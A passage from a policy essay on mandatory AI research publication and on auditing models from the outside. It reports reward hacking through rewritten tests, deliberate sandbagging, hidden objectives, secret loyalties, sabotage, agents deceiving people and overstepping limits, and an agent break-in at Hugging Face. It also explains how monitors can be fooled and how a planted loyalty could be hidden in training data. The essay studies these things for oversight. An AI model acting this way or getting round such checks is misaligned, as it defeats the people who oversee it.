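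Enforcement would depend on watching people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the smaller training runs that remained legal, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

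This would answer the objection about modest hardware more directly than any of the transparency rules, since a method that nobody discovers can't leak. It would also intrude more on researchers. Governments might find a hidden datacentre by its electricity use, but a small group of researchers working on an idea at home is much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could help authoritarian governments, but think a race to superintelligence would help those governments more.

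A long halt could also make a covert project more valuable. One of Plan A's authors pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage while lawful projects kept advancing. If everyone else had stopped, the country might use the same chips over a decade to develop methods ten or a hundred times more efficient, and then build the most powerful AI in the world. The reader who favoured controlling chip factories replied that intelligence agencies would probably find such a project, that the other side would then bomb it, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. Chip failure would matter only if governments had also closed the factories that could make replacements.

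## How mandatory publication changes companies' incentives

A government that bans a line of AI research has to catch people who would profit from doing it anyway. The AI Futures Project argues that compulsory publication would reduce that profit. Under total research transparency, rivals could read about a new method almost as soon as a company tested it, so the company would have less reason to race to find it first. Plan A would still limit algorithmic progress by law, and it treats the weaker incentive as a second safeguard.

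### What a head start is worth

According to the plan, leading AI companies owe their position mainly to better algorithms. Whether mandatory publication would stop a company from looking for further improvements depends on how quickly others could copy what it found.

Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to find and earns the company an extra $40 million a month until its rivals start using it. If the method stays secret, rivals might need eight months to discover it themselves. Under filtered transparency, researchers who change jobs might spread it in six months. Under full publication, rivals could read it immediately but would still have to train a model with it. A reasonable guess for that is two months, about as long as Ai2 took to train Olmo 3.

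| Arrangement | Months before rivals use the method | Extra income | Result after the $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 8 | $320 million | $220 million profit |
| Filtered transparency | 6 | $240 million | $140 million profit |
| Total research transparency | 2 | $80 million | $20 million loss |

Full publication would make this hypothetical project lose money, but a project that cost $50 million would still be profitable. The example also leaves out customers who stay with whichever company first offered them something better. One reader thought *AI 2040 Plan A* overstated the effect on research because it neglected the advantage of being first.

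Some companies would want better methods even without a head start. A company with a fifth of the world's AI chips benefits a great deal from anything that makes chips more productive, even if its competitors use it too. Chipmakers and cloud providers gain whenever AI becomes more useful to their customers.

Companies would also have a reason to put more effort into whatever stays secret. That includes most training data, so a company that wanted a lasting advantage would invest in its data. A company might also keep a promising idea in its researchers' heads until it was ready for a large training run, because the public database can only record what they do on the machines.

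### Reasoning that humans can't read

One example is "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words. People and other AI systems can check a written chain of thought for signs of trouble, but to write it, the model has to reduce thousands of numbers to a single word fragment at each step. A model that passed the numbers themselves to the next step might work better, but nobody could read its reasoning. Thomas Larsen said in an interview on Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast about AI and investment, that such designs would probably be somewhat less safe but could perform much better.

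When companies keep their research secret, a company deciding whether to research neuralese can't tell whether its competitors have already started. If they have, it could lose its customers by staying out, so it starts its own programme as a precaution. Every company may then end up with models that are hard to monitor, even if all of them would have preferred readable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR that they didn't use such architectures, according to the METR researcher's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That is reassuring about the models they had, but each company still has to guess what the others are researching.

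Under filtered transparency, auditors could see a company's neuralese programme but competitors officially couldn't, so the company could again hope for a head start. It would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese is less dangerous than it sounds, and its staff would know more about the subject than anyone else. Auditors who resisted this pressure could still recommend a ban on neuralese at every company, which would solve the problem without publication.

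Under full publication, each company could see that nobody was working on neuralese, so it would lose nothing by waiting. If one company did start, the others would notice and could copy the results. The first company would have made its models harder to monitor in return for a very short lead. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that outsiders would notice too, and could debate whether to allow the research before it invalidated safety cases that rely on readable reasoning.

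This is the most convincing part of the argument, because it addresses companies' fear of their rivals as well as their desire for profit. Under mandatory publication, a company that races only because its rivals might be racing could stop. But if one company developed a dangerous method such as neuralese anyway, publication would make things worse, because competitors could adopt it for the cost of a training run and those that refused would fall behind. Companies would have less reason to discover dangerous methods, but the methods would be cheaper to adopt, so governments would have to ban them quickly once someone had shown that they worked.

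Publication would make such a ban easier to enforce. It would also help with safety measures that require money or time, which Kokotajlo compares to seat belts and airbags in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A company that spends a tenth of its computing power on monitoring is at a disadvantage to one that spends none. If each could read the other's logs, both could agree to spend that much. Rivals would also make good inspectors, since they understand the technology and would benefit from exposing violations.

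### Credit for discoveries

People look for new methods for reasons other than money. Nevin Freeman, who hosts the Reserve podcast, argued that many AI researchers enjoy solving problems and want recognition for it. Compulsory publication would let them work at a company with enormous resources and still get public credit, as academics do. Freeman expected algorithms to improve faster under this system unless governments banned particular lines of research.

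The historical evidence mostly supports Freeman. Algorithms improved quickly between 2012 and 2023, and for most of that time the leading companies published their main methods, partly to recruit researchers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave the example of the transformer, which Google published and which OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses on. Investment also grew enormously in those years, so publication doesn't explain all of the progress, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

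Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found Freeman's argument plausible. Dean agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation, and expected regulators to find this extremely hard. They would have to weigh the dangers of each new method against the chance that the whole agreement would collapse while they waited.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a similar example from Plan A's own story. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let models go on learning while people use them. This could be worth a fortune, but it would undermine safety cases that depend on testing a model before release. Companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice and begin to argue about it. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators don't, and the two countries' leaders bargain and threaten until they agree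 on one. Full publication gives everyone else early warning of the research but doesn't prevent it, so the governments have to negotiate the ban.

The essay's author objects that the plan offers no way to settle such a dispute except a contest of power. Kokotajlo replies that the authors would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. The missing procedure is still a serious gap if most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

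### Krier's objection

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind expects publication to have the opposite effect on research from the one Freeman predicts. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that the plan deliberately weakens both commercial rewards and property rights. The plan is meant to let more companies reach the frontier by slowing progress and sharing methods. Krier says that presenting a cap on progress as a way to spread AI is like presenting rent control as a way to increase the supply of housing. Krier thinks governments that want AI to spread should encourage companies to develop products and customers to adopt them.

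The authors answer that they want fewer new algorithms, because nobody can make people forget a discovery. They expect AI at the level of top human experts to spread quickly enough without further encouragement. They accept that their plan would cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run, but think the alternative is a race that would probably kill everyone, including the companies' shareholders.

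Krier and Freeman could each be right about a different kind of research. Mandatory publication would discourage expensive projects that are profitable only if the company keeps the results to itself, and encourage cheaper ones that people do for credit or out of curiosity. The total effect could be positive or negative.

Patent law offers some evidence from outside AI. American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted them, but a 1999 law made most of them public 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, since the law didn't affect the European ones. After the change, other inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often. Companies that had faced the longest delays also spent somewhat more on research. Earlier disclosure seems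 to have helped innovation, which eases Krier's economic concern but weakens the case for using disclosure to slow research. However, a patent gives its owner an exclusive right to the invention. Total research transparency, as the AI Futures Project describes it, includes no such reward, so this evidence doesn't refute Krier.

The authors' answer works less well for methods that make AI safer. A company that found a better way to interpret a model's internal workings would have to publish that too, so it would have less incentive to do research that the authors want more of. Outside scientists could do some of this research, since they would have access to frontier models for the first time. Governments might have to pay for the rest.

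### Safety theatre

The AI Futures Project concedes that its proposal might encourage "safety theatre", in which companies make a show of careful testing but avoid the studies most likely to embarrass them. Suppose a team wants to test whether its model would mislead customers to increase the company's sales. Under total research transparency, anyone could ask for the results, including journalists, competitors and lawyers, so a manager worried about what they would find might suggest testing the model's politeness instead. Under filtered transparency, only a small group would see the results, so the team would have less to fear.

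A company gains less by avoiding a test because outsiders could buy computing time and run it themselves. But they would have to think of the test first, and the people who work with a model every day often have the best idea of where to look.

Companies can also manage appearances under secrecy. Larsen told Reserve that outside evaluators currently depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, which lets companies press them for more favourable reports. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare in early August that OpenAI was releasing only a few details at a time.

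Medicine has much more experience with compulsory disclosure. In 2000 the US government opened a public register of clinical trials, where researchers declare in advance what they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration probably made it harder to search the results for something that looked good, although other changes may have contributed to the drop. An R&D datacentre's logs could have a similar effect, because they would record the start of each experiment, before anyone knew its result.

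Registration is less useful if researchers ignore the rules. A later law required many trials to report their results within a year. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% of about 4,200 trials did so on time. Automatic logging should prevent this particular failure.

Neither measure helps if people avoid difficult work, as heart surgeons appear to have done after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon, in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. A company that must publish its safety results could similarly choose easy tests.

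Since the 1970s, pilots in the US have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't punish pilots for accidental violations that they report promptly.

AI regulators could borrow from both fields. They could require every company to run the same uncomfortable tests, so that no company would look bad just for running them. They could also be lenient with companies that promptly report problems they discover themselves. Keeping such reports confidential for a short period might also help, though it would be a step towards filtered transparency.

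### Who would lose, and what might persuade them

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably lose the most, since their business consists almost entirely of frontier models. Google would give up equally valuable methods but keep its own chips, search engine and other products. Mandatory publication would benefit companies behind the frontier, universities, and countries without a leading AI company, such as India. Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers that already publish weights and technical reports have less left to disclose.

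No company has a reason to publish first, because it would help every competitor and learn nothing in return. Larsen thinks the US is in the same position, because full publication without a deal with China would give away an advantage for nothing and make the race closer. But Larsen supports smaller steps without China, such as giving government experts and outside evaluators full access to what happens inside the companies. Kokotajlo's suggestion that the US should regulate its own companies first makes most sense if it begins with steps like these.

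The US may sacrifice less than it seems to. Kokotajlo puts its lead over China at about six months. If that lead consisted entirely of better methods, it would equal a factor of about 1.7 in effective compute if methods improved threefold a year, or about 3.2 if they improved tenfold. Dean estimates that the US has five or six times as much AI computing power as China, and expects the ratio to reach about ten by 2029. A deal that shared the methods but not the chips would therefore let the US keep the larger of its two advantages. However, the METR researcher warns that Plan A also restricts competition over chips, so that advantage would probably shrink too.

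China's leaders might also dislike the deal, since they would be agreeing to stay behind in chips. *Introducing Plan A* argues that they could agree anyway because China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China sees itself as losing, since it trails by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, which implies that the side ahead will be harder to persuade.

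Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The US has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but is less able to direct companies quickly. China's weakness in auditing and disclosure is a bigger problem for full publication than for an agreement that only counts chips, because full publication would require China to tolerate foreigners reading and criticising its research every day.

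A reader of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expected AI companies to use their influence over governments to obstruct and evade the rules, and warned that there isn't time to wait for proof as overwhelming as the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Larsen conceded that filtered transparency would be easier to achieve, but thought full publication was possible if enough people pushed for it.

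Fear may persuade some companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, Kokotajlo raised the estimated chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo was also encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had petitioned for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition.

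A leading company loses much less by supporting a slowdown than by publishing its methods, because it stays ahead if everyone slows down equally, while publication helps its competitors catch up. Even badly frightened executives might therefore prefer filtered transparency. Compensation or pressure could change their minds. Under Plan A, governments would control the supply of new chips and could refuse to sell any to a company that kept its research secret.

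## What outsiders can check without a copy of the weights

Under total research transparency, outsiders would get a company's code, some of its training data and paid access to machines that hold the weights, but not a copy of the weights. Publishing its methods would give the public a chance to learn what the company's models are like, though the company would lose part of its head start. Researchers disagree about how much the lack of a copy would limit an audit, partly because they disagree about whether a model's code and data reveal more than its weights do.

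### Auditing the recipe or the finished model

The AI Futures Project sees the main benefit of ordinary open-source software as letting users read a program and confirm that nobody has tampered with it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that training code and data are "far more auditable" than weights, which nobody can yet read the way they read code. Someone who suspects a model of following a hidden agenda should therefore prefer access to its training code and data over a copy of its weights.

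The comparison with software is limited because a calculator's source code determines its answers, while training code determines only how a model learns. One reader of the response would choose the weights for an audit today, because more techniques work with weights alone than with code and data alone. For example, an auditor with the weights can train a probe, a small program that detects a pattern in the model's internal numbers, such as one that accompanies cheating.

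The reader worried mainly about reward hacking, a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and the developer's program strengthens whatever scored well. Sometimes the model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. Companies can read all their own data and still fail to eliminate reward hacking. Even an auditor who found examples in the training records would struggle to predict what the model would do on a different task. But the reader saw some value in searching the code for places where training rewards unwanted behavior, then writing tests for those. They concluded only that nobody should be very confident either way.

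A second reader expected weights to matter more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. The model generates its own attempts during this stage, so nobody can inspect them beforehand. Reading them afterwards doesn't show how the model will behave in new situations, or whether training favoured hidden reasoning. A third reader argued the opposite, citing METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because tests on a finished model can't establish whether it has learned to behave well or only to evade monitoring.

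Anthropic found that its models, after learning to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. This behaviour would be hard to predict from the code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* explains that outsiders had neither the details of Anthropic's training set-up nor Claude's weights, so they couldn't tell whether the effect also occurred in other models and had to reproduce the experiment before they could study its cause.

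Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research questions by the access they require. Anyone who can chat with a model can prove that it can do something, because one example is enough. Measuring how often it does so requires a version that stays fixed. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, for example, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. A commercial chatbot also has hidden instructions and filters, so an outsider can't tell whether they or the model caused a behaviour. Open weights solve both problems. Explaining a behaviour by the model's internal workings requires access to those workings, and sometimes to the data or training code as well.

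Outsiders rarely get all of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average score for openness fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, with training data and computing power among the topics they disclosed least about. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Stanford (2025) describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque", though all three released open weights.

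### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested how well four teams could audit a language model that other researchers had given a secret objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model that anyone can download. Their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), describes how the original was made.

The secret concerned reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The designers first trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 quirks of these scorers, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model added film recommendations even to answers about photosynthesis. An auditor could easily notice such oddities one at a time, but it was difficult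 to work out that they all served to get higher scores.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises a test in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered the model's objective, while a team that could only send the model requests did not. This is good evidence that sending requests can be insufficient. It doesn't settle whether code and data are more useful than weights, because the successful team had both weights and data.

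Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and a search engine for its training data were key to solving it. Anthropic had also used the puzzle while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

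The quirks were unusually easy to find with the search engine because the training data contained documents that explained them. A company hiding an objective on purpose would have good reason not to leave such documents behind, and an objective that emerged by accident in reinforcement learning wouldn't come with any.

The public copy of the model was even harder to question than the original. Asking the original to complete a sentence about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about its quirks in 11% of attempts, but this almost never worked on the copy. The copy's internal numbers were more helpful, because one pattern appeared both when the model exploited a quirk and when it read the documents about the quirks. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they weren't sure that finding this pattern would have led an auditor to the answer.

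### Later audits

In later experiments, access to a model's internals has not reliably been enough to detect hidden behavior. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the question contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying the questions and probing the models' internals. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

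The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. That is still worse than guessing, but training was still useful, because a single worked example of the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Some honest models improved too, which made it hard to tell which models had underperformed on purpose, though an auditor who wants to know how capable a model is may not need to know that.

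*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The best extra tool raised this to 58% and didn't need the weights. It used a second AI system to write many different openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting a model's internals raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of easier models but helped little on harder ones.

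These figures partly reflect a weak auditor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and often failed to use good evidence from its tools. Stronger models might get more out of the same tools. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that access to the weights alone would greatly improve an audit.

Behavioural tests work better against a model that isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher examined five versions of a Claude model, three of which colleagues had trained to sabotage the company's work. Using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated auditor, the researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the damning conversations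 individually, but its overall report missed them among thousands of others.

One reason to publish transcripts is that they keep evidence that a redacted report could lose, even if nobody meant to conceal it. Under filtered transparency, the public might get only the redacted report. Publishing transcripts is also practical, since 2,100 of them at 50 kilobytes each would pass through an R&D datacentre's public connection in under two minutes.

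Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments to see when an auditor could work with less access. When they measured whether simple classifiers treated two groups of people differently, asking more questions and using a larger auditing program helped more than seeing the classifiers' internals. When they tried to detect lies by four language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and looking at more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. A company that refuses deep access could therefore compensate in some audits, but not all, by paying for more queries and computing power.

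### What Olmo's data made possible

Experiments with planted secrets show whether auditors can find something that is known to be there. Olmo's open data has also let researchers answer questions about an ordinary model. Ai2 lists several examples in *Who gets to understand AI?*

Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look better than it is. They needed the training text to find the paraphrases. The weights alone wouldn't have been enough, because a high score looks the same whether the model can solve the problem or has read a reworded version of it.

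A group at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities examined whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data is supposed to end, match the information the models use. Someone with only the weights could estimate a cutoff by asking about events from different months, but would need the training data to trace the answers to particular sources. Another group studied how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names, using a search engine that covers enormous collections of training text. Without that text, they could have recorded the model's answers but not compared them with its training data.

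Ai2 considers a fully open model essential in all these cases. That may be too strong for another of its examples, a study of demographic bias in medical uses. Researchers need only a fixed model to change a patient's race or sex in a question and compare the answers, although data would help explain where a bias came from. Research on open weights alone can also be valuable. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier.

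Total research transparency would allow only some of the work done on Olmo, because most of the training text would stay in the opaque database. Outsiders could perhaps submit a search and get back a count, such as the number of documents that mention two drugs together. These counts would answer many scientific questions while the documents stayed private. Operators would have to limit such searches, since someone could reconstruct private text by searching for one phrase after another.

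### Experiments on weights that stay in the datacentre

The same principle works for weights: outsiders' programs would run inside the datacentre, and only the results would come out. A remote researcher could in principle do nearly everything that the auditors in these experiments did:

| What the program does | Example | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| questions a fixed version of the model | comparing two checkpoints without filters or hidden instructions | operators may block dangerous requests |
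| reads its internal numbers | running a probe that looks for deception | the raw numbers can't leave |
| trains a copy | giving it one worked example of a test | the new weights can't leave either |
| repeats part of its original training | leaving out a suspicious set of documents | computing cost |

Outside investigators often lack even the simplest of these. The people who reviewed OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in couldn't question the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

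Querying a model remotely is fairly cheap. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least twenty H100 chips, which would cost $6,400 for 160 hours at two dollars per chip per hour. Repeating a training run would cost far more, up to $2.75 million even for the larger Olmo 3 model, and Plan A's limits on chips could raise prices. Universities could therefore afford to discover that a model behaves strangely, but might need a grant or a government's help to prove which part of its training was responsible.

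The proposal puts a model's activations, or internal numbers, in the opaque database. Researchers who study a model's internals could use a probe that reads the activations and returns a score, but they couldn't browse them for something unexpected. Size would be a problem even without this rule. Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model used in several of the audits, has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, so sending out the activations for a thousand-token conversation would take up the site's whole public connection for about 22 minutes. Most of the analysis would have to happen inside the site, probably with AI systems browsing the activations.

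Security reviews of outside programs would also let the operators obstruct critics. The operators could approve harmless experiments within a day and leave embarrassing ones in a queue. They could also refuse to let anyone train a model to misbehave because the result might be dangerous, and sometimes they would be right to refuse. A deadline for each decision and a public list of rejected programs would make abuse easier to spot.

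A remote researcher also has to trust that the right model ran. A dishonest company could answer from a better-behaved version, or report the model's response to a different question. Goyal and colleagues tested a simple form of the second trick on 1,500 small classifiers. They found that access to internals was decisive for detecting it, and that the layers closest to the input helped most. In an R&D datacentre, the American and Chinese monitoring devices should make such substitutions difficult, but an ordinary arrangement between a company and a university would include no monitoring of the machines.

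Someone with a downloaded copy avoids all these problems and can work in private. Under total research transparency, a company could read its critics' tests in the public database and train its next model to pass them, so auditors might need permission to keep a test secret until they had run it.

### Could the public tell that a model favours its maker?

A company could train its model to protect the company's interests and tell nobody. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term "secret loyalty" for cases like this, where somebody has intentionally made a model advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing it. The AI Futures Project thinks total research transparency would almost eliminate the danger, because American and Chinese monitors would record every step of training and the public could trace what was done. It trusts filtered transparency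 less, because if American companies all trained the same political bias into their models, government auditors might be too busy to notice, or might share the bias and not mind.

The public can already catch some favouritism by using a model. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Outsiders could not easily tell whether this explanation was true. The training records could help, since they would show whether anyone had rewarded the behaviour.

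To test whether a model favors its maker, outsiders could ask it for advice in thousands of invented situations, swapping the maker's name with a rival's. In 10,000 choices between two equally good products, chance would typically shift the result by about half a percentage point from 50%, so a model that chose its maker's product 52% of the time would stand out. Outsiders could ask earlier checkpoints the same questions to find the stage of training at which the preference appeared, then read the code for that stage.

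A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find. The model might treat every shopper fairly but give poor help to a journalist investigating the company. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing unless they knew the politician's name, even when they knew what triggered the loyalty. With the name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and much less often when harmless data had diluted the planted examples.

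Anyone checking whether a model favours its maker has the advantage of already knowing the maker's name. An auditor can also make thousands of attempts, whereas Lamerton and Roger made 30 with each technique. False alarms are a problem, however. When auditors used both the name and the triggering conditions, even models that hadn't been trained to be loyal sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint would help here too.

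The training data offered better evidence. An AI system read 100 random conversations from the training set and rated how worrying each one was. Even when only about 3% of the data was planted, one of the three conversations it rated most worrying was planted, which would be enough to start an investigation. A frontier company could hide its examples in a much larger collection, so an auditor would have to read most of it rather than a sample.

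Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that use the model's internals. In principle, researchers could use a probe to look for signs that the model gives one company special weight in its decisions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that these signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the company, and a model usually contains a lot of information about its maker. A narrow loyalty may also leave few traces.

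| Evidence | What it could reveal | Would the public have it under the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| conversations with the model | open or frequent favouritism | yes |
| code, prompts and scoring rules | instructions to favour the company | yes, on request |
| earlier checkpoints | when the preference appeared | only by running experiments on them |
| internal numbers | special treatment of the company | only through programs that return results |
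| training data | planted examples | a minority of it; AI systems could search the rest |

A company that wanted to give its model a secret loyalty would therefore do best to put it in the training data rather than the code. It could store the planted conversations among its customers' private chats, which belong in the opaque database anyway. The public would see that a training stage had used a certain set of private conversations, but not what they contained. So the claim that publication would nearly eliminate secret loyalties depends on whether the AI system that searches the hidden data would find the planted conversations.

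The company shouldn't supply the auditing system, because someone who can plant a secret loyalty in one model may be able to plant it in the auditor too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools and the models they evaluate from different sources. This could be fairly easy under Plan A, because Chinese developers would have little reason to build an auditing model that protects an American company, and the same is true of American developers and Chinese companies. Each government would still have to be satisfied that the other's auditor wasn't collecting secrets.

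Even an honest auditor could miss harmful training data that looks harmless. Researchers have shown that a model can pick up traits from training examples that don't mention them, and that filtering the examples doesn't always prevent this. If a company used this method to make its model loyal only in rare situations, auditors might find nothing by reading the data. They would have to rely on tests of the finished model, which are weakest at detecting this kind of loyalty.

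## How a safety case is examined in public

A safety case is an argument that a model is safe to use, based on test results and facts about the model's training and safeguards. Test results aren't enough on their own, because a test can expose a flaw, but passing it doesn't show that the model is safe. Outsiders can challenge both the reasoning and the evidence in a safety case, and they need different information for each.

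### Where a critic can break the argument

Suppose a company wants its newest model to write and run code on its research machines for three months. It claims that the model won't cause serious damage by working against the company during that time. An invented safety case might have three sub-claims and two assumptions:

| Part of the case | The company's support for it | How it could fail | What a critic would need |
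|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim: the model can't sabotage code unnoticed | it failed 48 of 50 sabotage exercises | it may have failed on purpose | transcripts, and permission to fine-tune the model on a worked example |
| Sub-claim: it wouldn't try | no sabotage in 2,000 test conversations | it may behave better when it recognises a test | the conversations, and records of real use for comparison |
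| Sub-claim: a monitoring program would catch it | the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted attempts | the five misses may share a method | all 100 attempts |
| Assumption: the model's written reasoning reveals its plans | the company never meant to train the reasoning to look good | it may have done so by accident | training code and logs |
| Assumption: the company has considered every serious danger | a list that its staff drew up | something may be missing | a description of everything the model can reach |

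Readers can raise some objections to a safety case if they know only the number of tests and the expected amount of use. For example, a model that commits sabotage in 0.15% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in 2,000 test conversations. If employees used that model a million times in three months, this rate would mean about 1,500 sessions with sabotage.

A critic who has only the company's argument could also attack how the company combines its sub-claims. Damage requires a model that can sabotage code, is inclined to, and gets past the monitor. If the company gives each sub-claim a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and multiplies the three, it gets a risk of one in a thousand. Multiplying is valid only if the sub-claims fail independently. A model that is good at recognising tests could fail the exercises on purpose, behave well in the conversations, and sabotage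 code only in situations the monitor handles badly. All three sub-claims would then be wrong for the same reason, and the risk could be as high as one in ten.

The monitor's score is harder for outsiders to judge. It caught 95 of 100 sabotage attempts in testing. If serious sabotage takes ten separate actions, and each has an independent 5% chance of going undetected, the model has practically no chance of completing it undetected. But if all five missed attempts split a harmful change between two files, a model that found this trick could use it ten times and evade the monitor every time. The published 95% is consistent with both possibilities. Someone who could read the five missed attempts might be able to tell which is true in an afternoon.

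### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

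METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings under three questions, which match the sub-claims in the example:

- Ability: agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- Inclination: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
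- Safeguards: the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and it was possible to disable or fool them.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

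Part of the evidence about safeguards came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the attack almost immediately. Current models plan in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR inferred that the same attack would be very hard for a model.

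METR gathered much of its other evidence by questionnaire. According to the METR researcher's essay in Planned Obsolescence, the team had to justify every question in advance, so it needed to settle the structure of its argument first. It could ask about a known worry such as neuralese, but it couldn't ask a broad question and follow up on odd answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

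Company lawyers cleared the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. As a result, few people at METR could discuss the material for months. During the exercise at Anthropic, only one person could, and they had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with their own manager. When METR could talk to a wider range of experts, those experts raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

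This process is reasonably good at testing suspicions that reviewers already have, but poor at challenging the assumption that the company has considered every danger, because a reviewer can't write a precise question about a danger nobody has thought of. Under total research transparency, outsiders could look through the training code and logs first and form their suspicions afterwards.

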